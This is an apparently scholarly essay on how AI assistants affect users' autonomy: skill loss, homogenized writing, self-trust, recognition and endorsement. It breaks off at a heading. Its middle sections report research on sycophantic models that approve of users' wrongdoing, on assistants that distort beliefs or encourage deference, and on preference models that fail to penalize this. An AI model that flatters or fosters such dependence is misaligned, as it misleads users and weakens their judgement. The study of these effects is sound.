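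Both experiments measured skill soon after people had used the assistant, and neither followed them for years. InfoQ (2026) notes that the programming study looked at learning something new, and that earlier observational research by Anthropic suggested AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80% when developers already have the relevant skills. Other evidence points towards the same risk for learners. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reviews published studies and concludes that general-purpose chatbots can impair memory and critical thinking when students use them without teaching safeguards. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper covered by FutureEd, has not yet been peer reviewed, and FutureEd cautions that it does not settle whether AI is harming learning, or by how much.

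These results also fit Mackenzie's dimensions only loosely. An opportunity in her sense is an option for how to live, so solving more practice problems counts only if the better performance leads to something such as a university place or a job. The competence she has in mind consists of skills such as interpreting one's feelings and imagining other ways to live, and a programmer can govern herself without knowing how to use Trio. The experiments show that how well people perform with an assistant can differ from how well they perform without one. Self-governance is at risk only if an assistant also weakens the skills a person uses to run her life, or if she needs the lost skill to carry out plans that matter to her. Surveys have linked frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking, which is closer to what Mackenzie means, but as Shen and Tamkin point out, surveys cannot show which causes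 which.

The mathematics students come closer to a real loss of autonomy than the programmers do. A sixteen-year-old does not yet know whether she will want to be an engineer or a nurse, and a weak grasp of mathematics can close off both careers several years later.

### Whose words and whose views

A person can also keep her skills but start to sound like someone else. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each country wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey text as they typed and could press a key to accept them.

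The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Agarwal and his co-authors converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and measured how similar the Indian and American essays were. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, out of a maximum of 1. To see which group had changed more, they compared essays by Indians using AI with essays by Americans writing alone, and essays by Americans using AI with essays by Indians writing alone. AI moved Indian writing towards American writing more than the other way round, though both effects were small.

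The suggestions affected more than the choice of topic. A simple program that guessed a writer's country from the text was right 82.9% of the time for leave requests written without AI, but only 60% for those written with it. In essays on Diwali, a Hindu festival of lights, people writing alone mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, and none writing alone did. That difference is too small to prove much, and the researchers cannot know what those three would have written unaided.

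The Indian participants finished 35% faster, used a more varied vocabulary and made no more grammatical mistakes than before, so by ordinary measures their writing did not get worse. A user may write more fluently while sounding less like herself, so competence and authenticity can also change independently within self-governance. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, offer a reason to care about this. Even the habits a writer doesn't choose, such as the words she associates with each other, reflect her background and preferences, while generated text tends towards an average.

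However, four short texts and a survey, completed for a fee of two dollars, are weak evidence about anyone's values. A participant in a hurry may accept "sushi" without believing it. Authenticity is at stake if the words change what she later thinks, and other experiments suggest that they can. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and colleagues, who found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. A friend can also change someone's views in conversation, but a friend usually gives reasons, and the listener knows whose reasons they are. A suggestion appears inside the writer's own sentence, often in the first person, and she may not notice that it has influenced her. On Christman's test, her new opinion is inauthentic if she would reject it on learning how she came to hold it. Some writers would reject it, and others would decide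 that the model's view was reasonable.

Training a model on the user's own words reduces the pull towards the average. Weinberg's model completed sentences in Argentine slang and described a pizza crust as "doradito", as he would have. But its training data came from seven months when he was careful about his language, and a filter had removed the remaining swearing, so it wrote like a better-behaved version of him. A user who relied heavily on such a model might drift towards its version of her, and that version would seem familiar to her.

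### When giving up a skill is a good trade

People have always given up skills to tools, and often gained by it. Schiller and her co-authors recall that in Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus objects to the invention of writing because people will depend on it instead of remembering. Today hardly anyone thinks that writing made people less free. The programmer Buijsman and colleagues describe, who codes better with an assistant than she once did alone, is a modern case. According to this reply, autonomy depends on what a person can do with everything available to her, so losing a skill can leave her more autonomous overall.

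The reply is sound in many cases, and it fits AAC users especially well, because the assistant mostly replaces an ability they lost to illness or injury. But it assumes that there is a gain. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took the longest and learned the least, so they gave up a skill without gaining anything. Where there is a real gain, the trade raises autonomy only if the person has secure access to the assistant, can notice its errors, and does not need the lost skill to judge what it produces.

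Writing is such a favourable comparison because access to it is secure. A notebook works in the mountains, and its manufacturer cannot change what is in it. Weinberg's suggestions depended on a network connection, and he had to turn them off on a camping trip. He lost little, because he could still type whatever he wanted to say. A person who had come to rely on an assistant to find her words would have been much worse off. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they no longer had the tool. Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues also warn that subscription-based AI services can cost more than vulnerable users can afford. Even secure access can come on bad terms, as when Denise's managers can read what she types.

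Some errors take no special skill to notice. A traveller whose navigation app sends her to the wrong street can see that she is not at her hotel. But AI systems often fail without warning, and Buijsman and colleagues add that even a system's stated confidence can mislead. Weinberg could tell when a suggestion was wrong because he was the authority on what he meant to say. When he was helping a friend fix some code, the model's suggestions were useless in 66 of 68 messages, and he ignored them. A student who asks a chatbot how to solve an equation she does not understand cannot judge the answer this way. Errors also have to be noticed in time. It is of little use to Denise to discover at the grievance hearing that an assistant cited the wrong clause.

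A person who can notice an assistant's errors when she starts using it may lose that ability later, because she has handed over the skill she used to check its work. An experienced programmer sees that a piece of generated code is wrong because she has written similar code herself. After some years without writing code, she may no longer notice such errors. Buijsman and colleagues report that financial professionals who relied on decision-support systems described a decline in both their knowledge of customers and their ability to work without the system. The wide gap on error-finding questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz is troubling for the same reason, since people need to find errors to supervise AI.

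One rough test of this condition is whether someone who had never had the skill could tell good results from bad ones. People who cannot cook can still judge a meal, so they lose little autonomy by leaving the cooking to others, but people who have never studied medicine usually cannot judge a diagnosis. Shen and Tamkin describe a study of small businesses in Kenya in which advice from GPT-4 helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. One plausible explanation is that the successful owners could tell which advice to ignore, though they may also have had more money to act on it. A person can also keep the part of a skill she needs for judging results and give up the rest. Shen and Tamkin expect that, as AI tools spread, remembering the exact form of commands will matter less and understanding how a program fits together will matter more.

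Someone who never learned a skill is in a worse position than someone who has let it lapse. A professional who delegates a task already has the judgement to supervise it and can keep that judgement by practising now and then, but a beginner who delegates may never acquire it. The offloading reply is therefore weakest for students, and the tutoring software in the Turkish school, which gave hints but withheld answers, was a reasonable compromise for them. Adults who know the risk are free to accept a worse compromise, and busy adults often will.

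The reply is hardest to extend to the skills of self-governance. A person who delegates arithmetic still decides what the sums are for, and a wrong total stays wrong whatever she thinks of it. But if she asks an assistant what she wants from her marriage, she can check the answer only against her own feelings and values. If the answer also changes those feelings and values, as the opinionated models changed people's views, she will find no error in it. She can still use the assistant's help, as Denise does when it describes a student nurse's week so that she can imagine living it. But she has to do the comparing herself, because she needs that skill to judge everything else the assistant does for her.

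## What an assistant's advice and praise do to self-trust and standing

A person can competently compare an assistant's answer with her own feelings and values and still not believe that her conclusion should settle anything. Paul Benson isolated this loss in a case adapted from *Gaslight*, a 1944 film in which a husband manipulates his wife into thinking she is going mad. Benson replaced the villain with a kind doctor who believes the medicine of his day, according to which women with strong passions and lively imaginations are mentally ill. The doctor tells his wife that she has this illness. She trusts him and his profession, and becomes helpless and disoriented because she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for what she does.

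Her reasoning is sound, since she drew a sensible conclusion from what respected authorities told her. She may also approve of her own motives, so she may still count as self-governing on an endorsement theory. Benson concludes that she has lost the sense that her judgement counts.

Buijsman and colleagues class a loss of confidence in one's judgement as a loss of competence, so they could object that she has lost an ability. One way to tell lost confidence from lost ability is by how the person would recover. If a second doctor convinced her that the illness did not exist, she could go back to running her affairs that afternoon, whereas a programmer who has lost a skill needs months of practice. Over time, though, her loss of confidence would probably lead to a loss of ability.

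An AI assistant is more like the sincere doctor than the film's villain, because many people trust its answers and it is not trying to take the user's property. Suppose Denise tells her assistant whenever a patient looks worse to her. Each time, it reminds her that she has no clinical training and that the nurses are monitoring him. Every reply is true and polite. After a year she no longer tells the nurses what she sees, although she still notices changes as well as she did before.

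### Whether a machine can recognize anyone

Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth would look for the cause of such a change in how others treat Denise, since they hold that self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem depend on recognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories of recognition assume that people need feedback from others to develop a practical identity. In Honneth's version, as Brinck and Balkenius (2018) summarize it in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, the love of family and friends gives a person basic self-confidence, which is close to what Anderson and Honneth call self-trust. Equal rights give her self-respect, and a community that values her abilities gives her self-esteem. If an assistant could recognize its user, it might supply some of this to people who get too little of it.

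One argument that an assistant cannot give a person recognition goes back to the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte. As Kauppinen explains in *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*, Fichte thought that a person becomes aware of her freedom when someone summons her to do something. Unlike a push, a summons leaves her to decide whether to comply. Whoever issues it must take her to be free and rational, which requires having those concepts and therefore being a rational agent. Fichte concluded that neither party can recognize the other unless both do.

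Honneth and others doubt that this explains self-consciousness, since a person must already have some self-awareness to notice that someone is addressing her. The argument about machines depends only on the weaker claim that to treat someone as answerable is to make demands on her and to be open to her demands in return. An assistant can produce the sentence "you should apologize to him", but it has no grievance if the user ignores the advice, and she cannot make the assistant answer for the harm if the advice was bad.

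van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, base a stronger conclusion on a similar idea. They hold that dignity is a relation between persons who respect one another, and that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities for such respect. Because people readily attribute human qualities to chatbots, they often treat them as they would treat moral agents. The three philosophers think that this can offend a user's own dignity, and their subtitle calls chatbot use "a violation of self-respect". Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, make a related complaint about Replika, a companion app. Drawing partly on a study of personal experience with the app, they argue that such technology risks dehumanizing users by inviting their emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible".

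The charge that users violate their own self-respect seems too strong for most use. Thanking a chatbot out of habit gives it no more of a claim on the user than swearing at a car gives the car on its driver. The charge is more plausible when someone asks an assistant's permission to be angry or feels guilty about closing the app. She is then treating the assistant as having a claim on her that nobody has.

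A deflationary reply is that only the effect on the user matters, not whether the machine really recognizes anyone. Honneth's theory gives this reply some support. As Kauppinen reads him, people need recognition as a matter of empirical fact, because without self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem they cannot use the capacities they have. If recognition matters because of these effects, anything else that produced them would do as well. Brinck and Balkenius defend a deflationary account for robots, in which recognition means acknowledging the other as an individual and appears in behaviour that engineers could build into a machine. But they argue that a robot that imitates feelings to win a user's attachment may threaten her self-confidence, self-respect or self-esteem, and they blame its designers.

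Kauppinen's criticism of Honneth also limits the deflationary reply. If recognition matters only through a person's experience of it, then domination that she does not notice cannot reduce her autonomy. Kauppinen therefore adds that autonomy also requires an actual social standing free from domination, marginalization and emotional exclusion. A tenant might feel respected by her assistant while the housing office throws away her letters, and that feeling would not improve her standing with the office.

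Mackenzie's account can accommodate both positions because it lists self-evaluative attitudes and social recognition as separate conditions. The deflationary reply is plausible for the attitudes, which are psychological states with many possible causes. It fails for recognition, which consists in how other people and institutions treat a person. When the hospital finally accepted that the decision about the ventilator was Ms B.'s to make, it had to act differently, and no change in an assistant's manner towards her could have had that result. However, an institution that uses an assistant to make or communicate its decisions can grant or refuse recognition through it, as it can through a form or a letter.

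### Preparing someone for other people

An assistant that cannot recognize a user may still help her get recognition from others. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, come close to this view. They imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion because she cannot emotionally or financially care for a child. She cannot discuss it with her family or most of her friends because she fears they would reject her for even considering it. A chatbot lets her think through her preferences, plan her finances and find out about clinics and safety. Kempt and colleagues call this a "reflective moment", which helps her distinguish what she wants from what the people around her expect.

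One explanation of when an assistant's help leaves a choice in the person's own hands uses a standard model of decisions. For example, someone is choosing between premium, basic and no health insurance for the next ten years. She thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems, and she gives each outcome a number for how much she would like it.

| Choice | If she has health problems | If she stays healthy | Average at 20% risk | Average at 60% risk |
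|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

At a risk of 20%, going without insurance has the highest average. Suppose an adviser, human or machine, shows her that a genetic condition raises her risk to 60%. Premium insurance now has the highest average, as the last column shows. The adviser has changed her decision, but the numbers for what she wants are still her own. An adviser who told her how much she ought to mind being uninsured would be choosing those numbers for her. Kempt and colleagues count the first kind of help as supporting autonomy and warn against systems that build and solve the whole problem for the person.

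In practice the line is less clear than the table suggests. The pregnant woman may not have settled numbers for an assistant to respect, because she is still working out how much her family's good opinion matters to her. If the assistant asks how she would feel a year after each choice, it is helping her find her values and may also be shaping them.

Kempt and colleagues also argue that a chatbot's advice is not a judgement about the user as a person, because the chatbot responds by matching what she types with patterns in its training data. Nobody can blame it for a mistake, and it has no interests of its own, so it is not trustworthy in the way a friend can be. They conclude that people should not automate their relations, though machines can widen and support them.

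Their example does not measure how often this happens, but it suggests how an assistant could help someone whom others dismiss. The woman goes to the clinic knowing her options and able to say why she is there, and the staff can treat the decision as hers. If she talks only to the chatbot, she may feel surer of herself, but nobody in her life will treat her any differently. Similarly, Denise could use an assistant to work out what to tell a union representative, or she could complain to it every night and never approach the union.

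*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that nearly a third of American teenagers report talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". Some of them may have nobody else who would listen, while others may be avoiding people who would listen but might disagree.

### What flattery does to confidence

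Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective and self-image, not just her factual claims. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it has both contradicted and flattered her.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The evaluations date from March to August 2025, so they do not cover newer models.

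Three experiments tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and that the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote to the other person in the dispute. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of chat. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

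| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, with approval compared to disapproval | Willingness to repair, with approval compared to disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict; reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict; reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own past conflict; live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

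An exploratory analysis of the participants' letters gave a similar result. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed that a person had written them. The label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports the deflationary reply in the dispute about recognition, as far as attitudes are concerned, because approval raised people's confidence whether or not they thought it came from a human. Participants did care who was speaking, since they trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly.

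The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. In the live chat, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of the model treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". One therefore cannot tell from the results how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism that lowered people's confidence. A model that condemns every user, whatever she did, is no better a guide to her conduct than one that praises every user, and it may damage her self-trust in something like the way the doctor damaged his wife's.

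It is also unclear which participants in the live chat were mistaken. The researchers asked for conflicts that resembled ambiguous situations, and no forum had judged those conflicts. Some participants who felt more in the right after eight rounds of agreement may have been in the right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that approval produces unwarranted confidence, because Reddit users, though fallible, had judged those actions to be wrong.

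In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Peking University researcher Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments had established a causal link but questioned their method and interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right human baseline depends on the AI's role. People expect more agreement from an assistant than from a neutral adviser, and users often want one system to be both. The researchers defended using uninvolved strangers as the baseline on the grounds that people often regard AI systems as neutral. This is a good reason when the user wants an outside opinion. A close friend might also take the user's side, but the friend knows her and will have to live with the consequences if she behaves badly.

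*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that a sycophantic assistant can make even a careful user overconfident without saying anything false, because it distorts which evidence she sees. Suppose a player has to guess the rule behind groups of three numbers. The rule is that the numbers rise, but she thinks they must be even numbers that rise by two. An assistant inclined to confirm her guess shows her 4, 6, 8 and then 20, 22, 24. If she assumes these were picked at random from all the groups that fit the rule, she is rational to become more confident in her guess, since two such groups would be an unlikely coincidence if any rising numbers were allowed. The example 3, 7, 50 would have shown her that she was wrong.

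In an experiment with a task of this kind, the confidence of 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect was small, and individual results varied so much that many participants must have become less confident. The reasoning behind the rise still matters for self-trust. Like the doctor's wife, the player reasons well from a biased source, but she comes to trust herself too much rather than too little. Neither can discover the error just by thinking harder about what she has been told.

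This also makes an assistant's praise a poor remedy for someone who trusts herself too little. An assistant might correctly tell the doctor's wife that she is sane. But if it would have reassured her whatever she described, its answer gives her no evidence about her sanity, and it might equally have told her husband that he was right to be worried. Confidence gained this way may also depend on continued praise. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that praise can comfort people in the short term, but that long exposure may lead them to seek affirmation from the system instead of developing a balanced sense of their own worth. Cheng's experiments cannot confirm this because they measured a single interaction.

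### Confidence and answering to others

Unwarranted confidence also threatens Mackenzie's accountability condition, because it makes a person less willing to revise a decision in response to a good objection. Suppose Denise and her husband quarrel about money, each describes the quarrel to an assistant, and the assistant tells each of them that they behaved reasonably. When they next speak, each has what looks like an independent opinion on their side, and so less reason to think the other might have a point.

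Some of Cheng's results support this account. The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was more objective. If Denise believes that a neutral party has already judged the matter, she may hear her husband's objections as bias.

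A person can refuse to apologize and still be accountable. A woman who is sure she did nothing wrong can explain herself, listen to the reply and change her mind if the reply is convincing. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would make amends, not whether they would hear the other person out, so the experiments measure accountability only indirectly. Their most relevant question was whether participants should change something about themselves.

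Overconfidence can also lower a person's standing. Accountability is mutual, so someone who expects others to consider her reasons has to consider theirs. If Denise stops considering other people's reasons, her husband may stop explaining himself to her, and colleagues who never see her concede a point may stop asking what she thinks. An assistant that only raised its users' confidence could therefore give them more self-trust but less recognition, leaving them worse off in self-authorization overall.

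Self-confidence sometimes helps people use an assistant well. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who handle information for a living, and collected 936 examples of how they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in their own ability to do a task reported more critical thinking when they used AI for it, while those more confident in the AI reported less. Many said their thinking had shifted towards checking information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and overseeing the task.

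These are only associations in self-reported data, and people who are good at a task may be both more confident in themselves and better able to see what needs checking. The results also don't imply that flattery would make workers more careful. In Cheng's experiments, flattery strengthened participants' belief that they were right, and in two of the three studies it raised their trust in the model by 6 to 9%. In Lee's survey, confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI were associated with opposite tendencies, so we can't use it to predict what happens when both rise.

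The survey also asked about confidence in doing a particular task, which is closer to self-trust in Formosa's sense than to what the doctor's wife lost. The woman who lets her brother decide about her lease might rate her ability to read a contract highly. To detect a loss like hers, a researcher would have to ask users whether their own view or the assistant's prevailed when they disagreed, and why.

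### Who sets the terms

Researchers who study assistive technology have given more attention to whose view prevails, because disabled people often receive help on terms that others have chosen. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* analyses 90 papers on disability and social life, selected from 605 published between 2011 and 2025. It finds that this literature tended to use "autonomy" to mean independence, or doing things without help. It proposes replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" It calls the goal relational sovereignty, a person's recognized power to choose between independence and interdependence and to set the purpose of the help.

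Their framework has two axes, one running from independence to interdependence and the other from conditional to recognized authority. Someone who does a task alone because no help is available is independent, but she has not chosen the terms. In a study the researchers cite, some wheelchair users preferred to have a carer do a task because using the device was not worth the effort. If the carer accepts that choice, the users rely on another person but keep their authority. On this view, dependence means living on terms that someone else has imposed, not receiving help, and a person can be dependent while alone with a machine.

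The researchers based this conclusion on their interpretation of other people's studies and did not test whether giving users more authority improves their lives. Studies of blind people working with sighted partners complicate the conclusion. Preparing together can make a blind person more independent later, but even help she needs can frustrate her when it comes as an intervention. So a person may have a say in the overall arrangement and still lose it at particular moments.

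Applied to AI assistants, the framework draws attention to what a user can make an assistant do rather than how warmly it addresses her. Denise has some authority if she can tell it to stop reassuring her, to argue her husband's side, or to keep her conversations from her managers, and it complies. Her authority is recognized in the fuller sense only if the people who control the assistant accept these choices. A hospital that let her change the assistant's tone but not who could read the logs would give her only the less important choice.

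Authority over the terms also includes being able to refuse the assistant and deal with a person. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that patients may justifiably expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter, and that a chatbot cannot provide it, even if patients find its messages more empathetic than a doctor's. A patient who chooses to describe her symptoms to a chatbot because she is embarrassed or cannot sleep loses no standing. But if her clinic sends all her questions to the chatbot and gives her no way to reach a doctor, she does lose standing, because the clinic has decided that no doctor needs to hear her, however kindly the chatbot words its answers.

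## Can one endorsement test cover all three dimensions?

Imagine two widows in their sixties, Irene and Paula, who use the same AI assistant to look after their money. It pays their bills, sorts the bank's letters and suggests what to do with their savings. At the end of each month, it asks whether they are happy with how it has handled things. Both sincerely say yes, but they differ on six of Mackenzie's seven conditions.

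| Condition | Irene | Paula |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | She can cancel the assistant, and nobody else sees what she types | Her son holds the password and reads her conversations |
| Opportunity | She compared eight savings accounts | The assistant shows her the two accounts her son picked |
| Competence | She did her own accounts for thirty years and still checks a statement now and then | She has forgotten how to read a statement |
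| Authenticity | She has always disliked paperwork and is content to be rid of it | Her father and then her husband dealt with money; she knows this is why she leaves it to others, and she doesn't mind |
| Accountability | She can tell her daughter why she chose her savings fund | She says that the assistant recommended hers |
| Self-evaluative attitudes | She overruled the assistant last spring and thinks she was right | She thinks money is beyond her |
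| Social recognition | The bank phones her | The bank phones her son |

The monthly answer bears directly only on authenticity. On the non-alienation standard, which Mackenzie adopts, this condition depends on a person's attitude to her own motives, so the obvious way to assess it is to ask her. Irene and Paula have different histories, but neither would reject her wish to leave money to the assistant if she thought about where that wish came from, so their yes is accurate on this point. The other six conditions concern what others allow them to do, what they know how to do, how they regard themselves and how others treat them. A woman can be content with her assistant whether or not she meets these conditions.

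A "no" from Paula would have revealed more. If she disliked her son reading her messages, she might say she was unhappy, and anyone who asked why would learn about the password. Asking whether a user approves can therefore help detect a loss on any dimension, if she notices the loss and minds it. Paula knows that her son reads her messages but doesn't mind, and she hasn't noticed that there are other accounts.

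Philosophers have used similar pairs. Mele's Ann and Beth have the same values but acquired them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Andrea Westlund's example of two fundamentalist women. Both accept a subordinate position, but only one is prepared to respond to people who criticise it, even if their arguments do not convince her. Westlund counts only this woman as autonomous. Asking the two women whether they accept their position would not distinguish them.

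### What approval misses on each dimension

Approval can hide poor options when a person's preferences have adapted to what is available. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fox who decides he does not want the grapes he cannot reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elster distinguished this from learning, such as tasting the grapes and finding them sour. His fox changes his mind, without realising it, to escape the discomfort of wanting them.

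Paula's case is milder, since she never knew about the other accounts and so had nothing to give up. She compares the two she has seen and is pleased with the better one. A person's approval depends on what she thinks she could have had instead, so whoever controls what she hears about influences what she approves of. Even if Marilyn Friedman is right that a woman can autonomously stay with an abusive husband, the woman's options are still poor. Penczek notes that Mackenzie's conditions of freedom and opportunity are "external" ones, which concern a person's surroundings.

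Competence presents a different problem, because a person has to use it to give her answer. Suppose the charges on both women's savings funds double. Irene sees this on her statement and complains, but Paula cannot read hers and is as happy as before. Similarly, a user whose judgement has weakened must use that weakened judgement to assess the change. The students who practised mathematics with a chatbot and overestimated what they had learned made a mistake of this kind. A woman who has forgotten how to drive discovers it when she next gets behind the wheel, but a user whose assistant is always available may never have to manage without it, and so may never notice what she has lost.

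On the third dimension, self-authorization, a deferential user's approval may only repeat the assistant's judgment. If Paula thinks the assistant knows better than she does, she is happy with the arrangement because the assistant chose it, and she would have been just as happy with the other account if it had chosen that. Her approval would be informative only if there were some arrangement she would reject.

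The problem is worse if the assistant also tends to agree with the user. Cheng and colleagues had widely used models, including GPT-5, respond to the conversations from their live-chat experiment. These models approved of the users' actions about as often as the version the researchers had set up to flatter. If Paula asked such a model whether she was right to rely on it, she might well hear that she was, and then neither she nor the model would be checking the other.

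Recognition depends on what other people do. The bank phones Paula's son whether or not she is content, and she may not know that it does. Ms B., by contrast, was sure that the decision about her ventilator was hers, but the hospital disputed this for months. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* makes the related criticism that self-determination theory explains whether people act willingly but explains little about power when they come up against entrenched norms.

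### When many small approvals add up

Irene too can go wrong if she gives her approval often enough, even if each approval seems safe. In January she lets the assistant pay the electricity bill, in February she hands over the insurance renewal, and in March the tax return. Each time she thinks it over and sensibly decides that she would rather spend the afternoon in the garden. Three years later, her daughter asks whether she can afford a new roof, and Irene realises that she doesn't know and couldn't work it out. She would have refused this outcome if someone had offered it to her as a single package at the start.

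None of her decisions was foolish. A little practice is enough to keep a skill, so the early handovers barely affected hers. She lost it with the last few, when she had no practice left. She also compared each month with the one before, never with the first. If an assistant had asked for her approval for every task, she would have given it every time.

The sum of many uses can also affect how a person regards herself. *AI-Mediated Self* reports a concern among researchers, greatest for neurodivergent people, about "social camouflaging", in which AI systems help to erase signs of a person's identity and so weaken her self-acceptance. An autistic man who has an assistant soften one blunt email is probably glad he did. But if it softens all his messages for years, his colleagues will know only the softened version of him, and he may come to think that the blunt version is unacceptable.

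One remedy is to ask about the total, which would be easy for an assistant that keeps a record of what it has taken over. If Irene saw a list of 36 tasks, she might take five of them back, or she might be so used to the arrangement that the list didn't trouble her. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares gradual changes of this kind to relationships in which people "lose themselves" and only realise it years later.

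### What users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic searched conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for what they call situational disempowerment. An interaction disempowers someone in this sense if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentically her own, or her actions less in line with her values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or lead her to put economic needs above the environment when that is not her own view. Or she might be short of time and let it write a public comment that fails to express her position.

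A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they counted a conversation as having potential for distorted action if the user largely handed over a decision that involved her values. They sampled 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

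Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

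The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, users had apparently acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted. Summaries of these conversations include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrative rather than exact quotations. In 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of them. Most of these users kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret. Some other users, like Paula, asked the assistant's permission for everyday decisions or told it that it knew better than they did. Conversations with more of this deference were more likely to contain signs of harm.

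To find out whether users approved of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, and this was true for all three kinds. The share was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had apparently acted against their values or made value judgements that were not their own.

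This is what one would expect if approval reflects only the losses that a person has noticed, but the result is partly built into the method. The researchers often identified distorted actions and value judgements from users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation seldom give it a thumbs up. The raters had also chosen to give feedback, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

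Users may have been right to give high ratings to conversations with potential for disempowerment. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter to her sister and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, even if a classifier flags that she delegated a personal matter. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a conversation did no harm.

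This affects how assistants behave, because developers use people's preferences to train them. Developers often build a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer, and reward the assistant for replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generating 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the model scored highest neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it much.

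Even perfect classification would have missed much of what Mackenzie means by autonomy. A prisoner can be empowered in the study's sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. The study concerns outcomes, so it counts lost skills only if they affect a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also examines conversations one at a time, so it could not have detected Irene's gradual loss.

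### Asking at a different time

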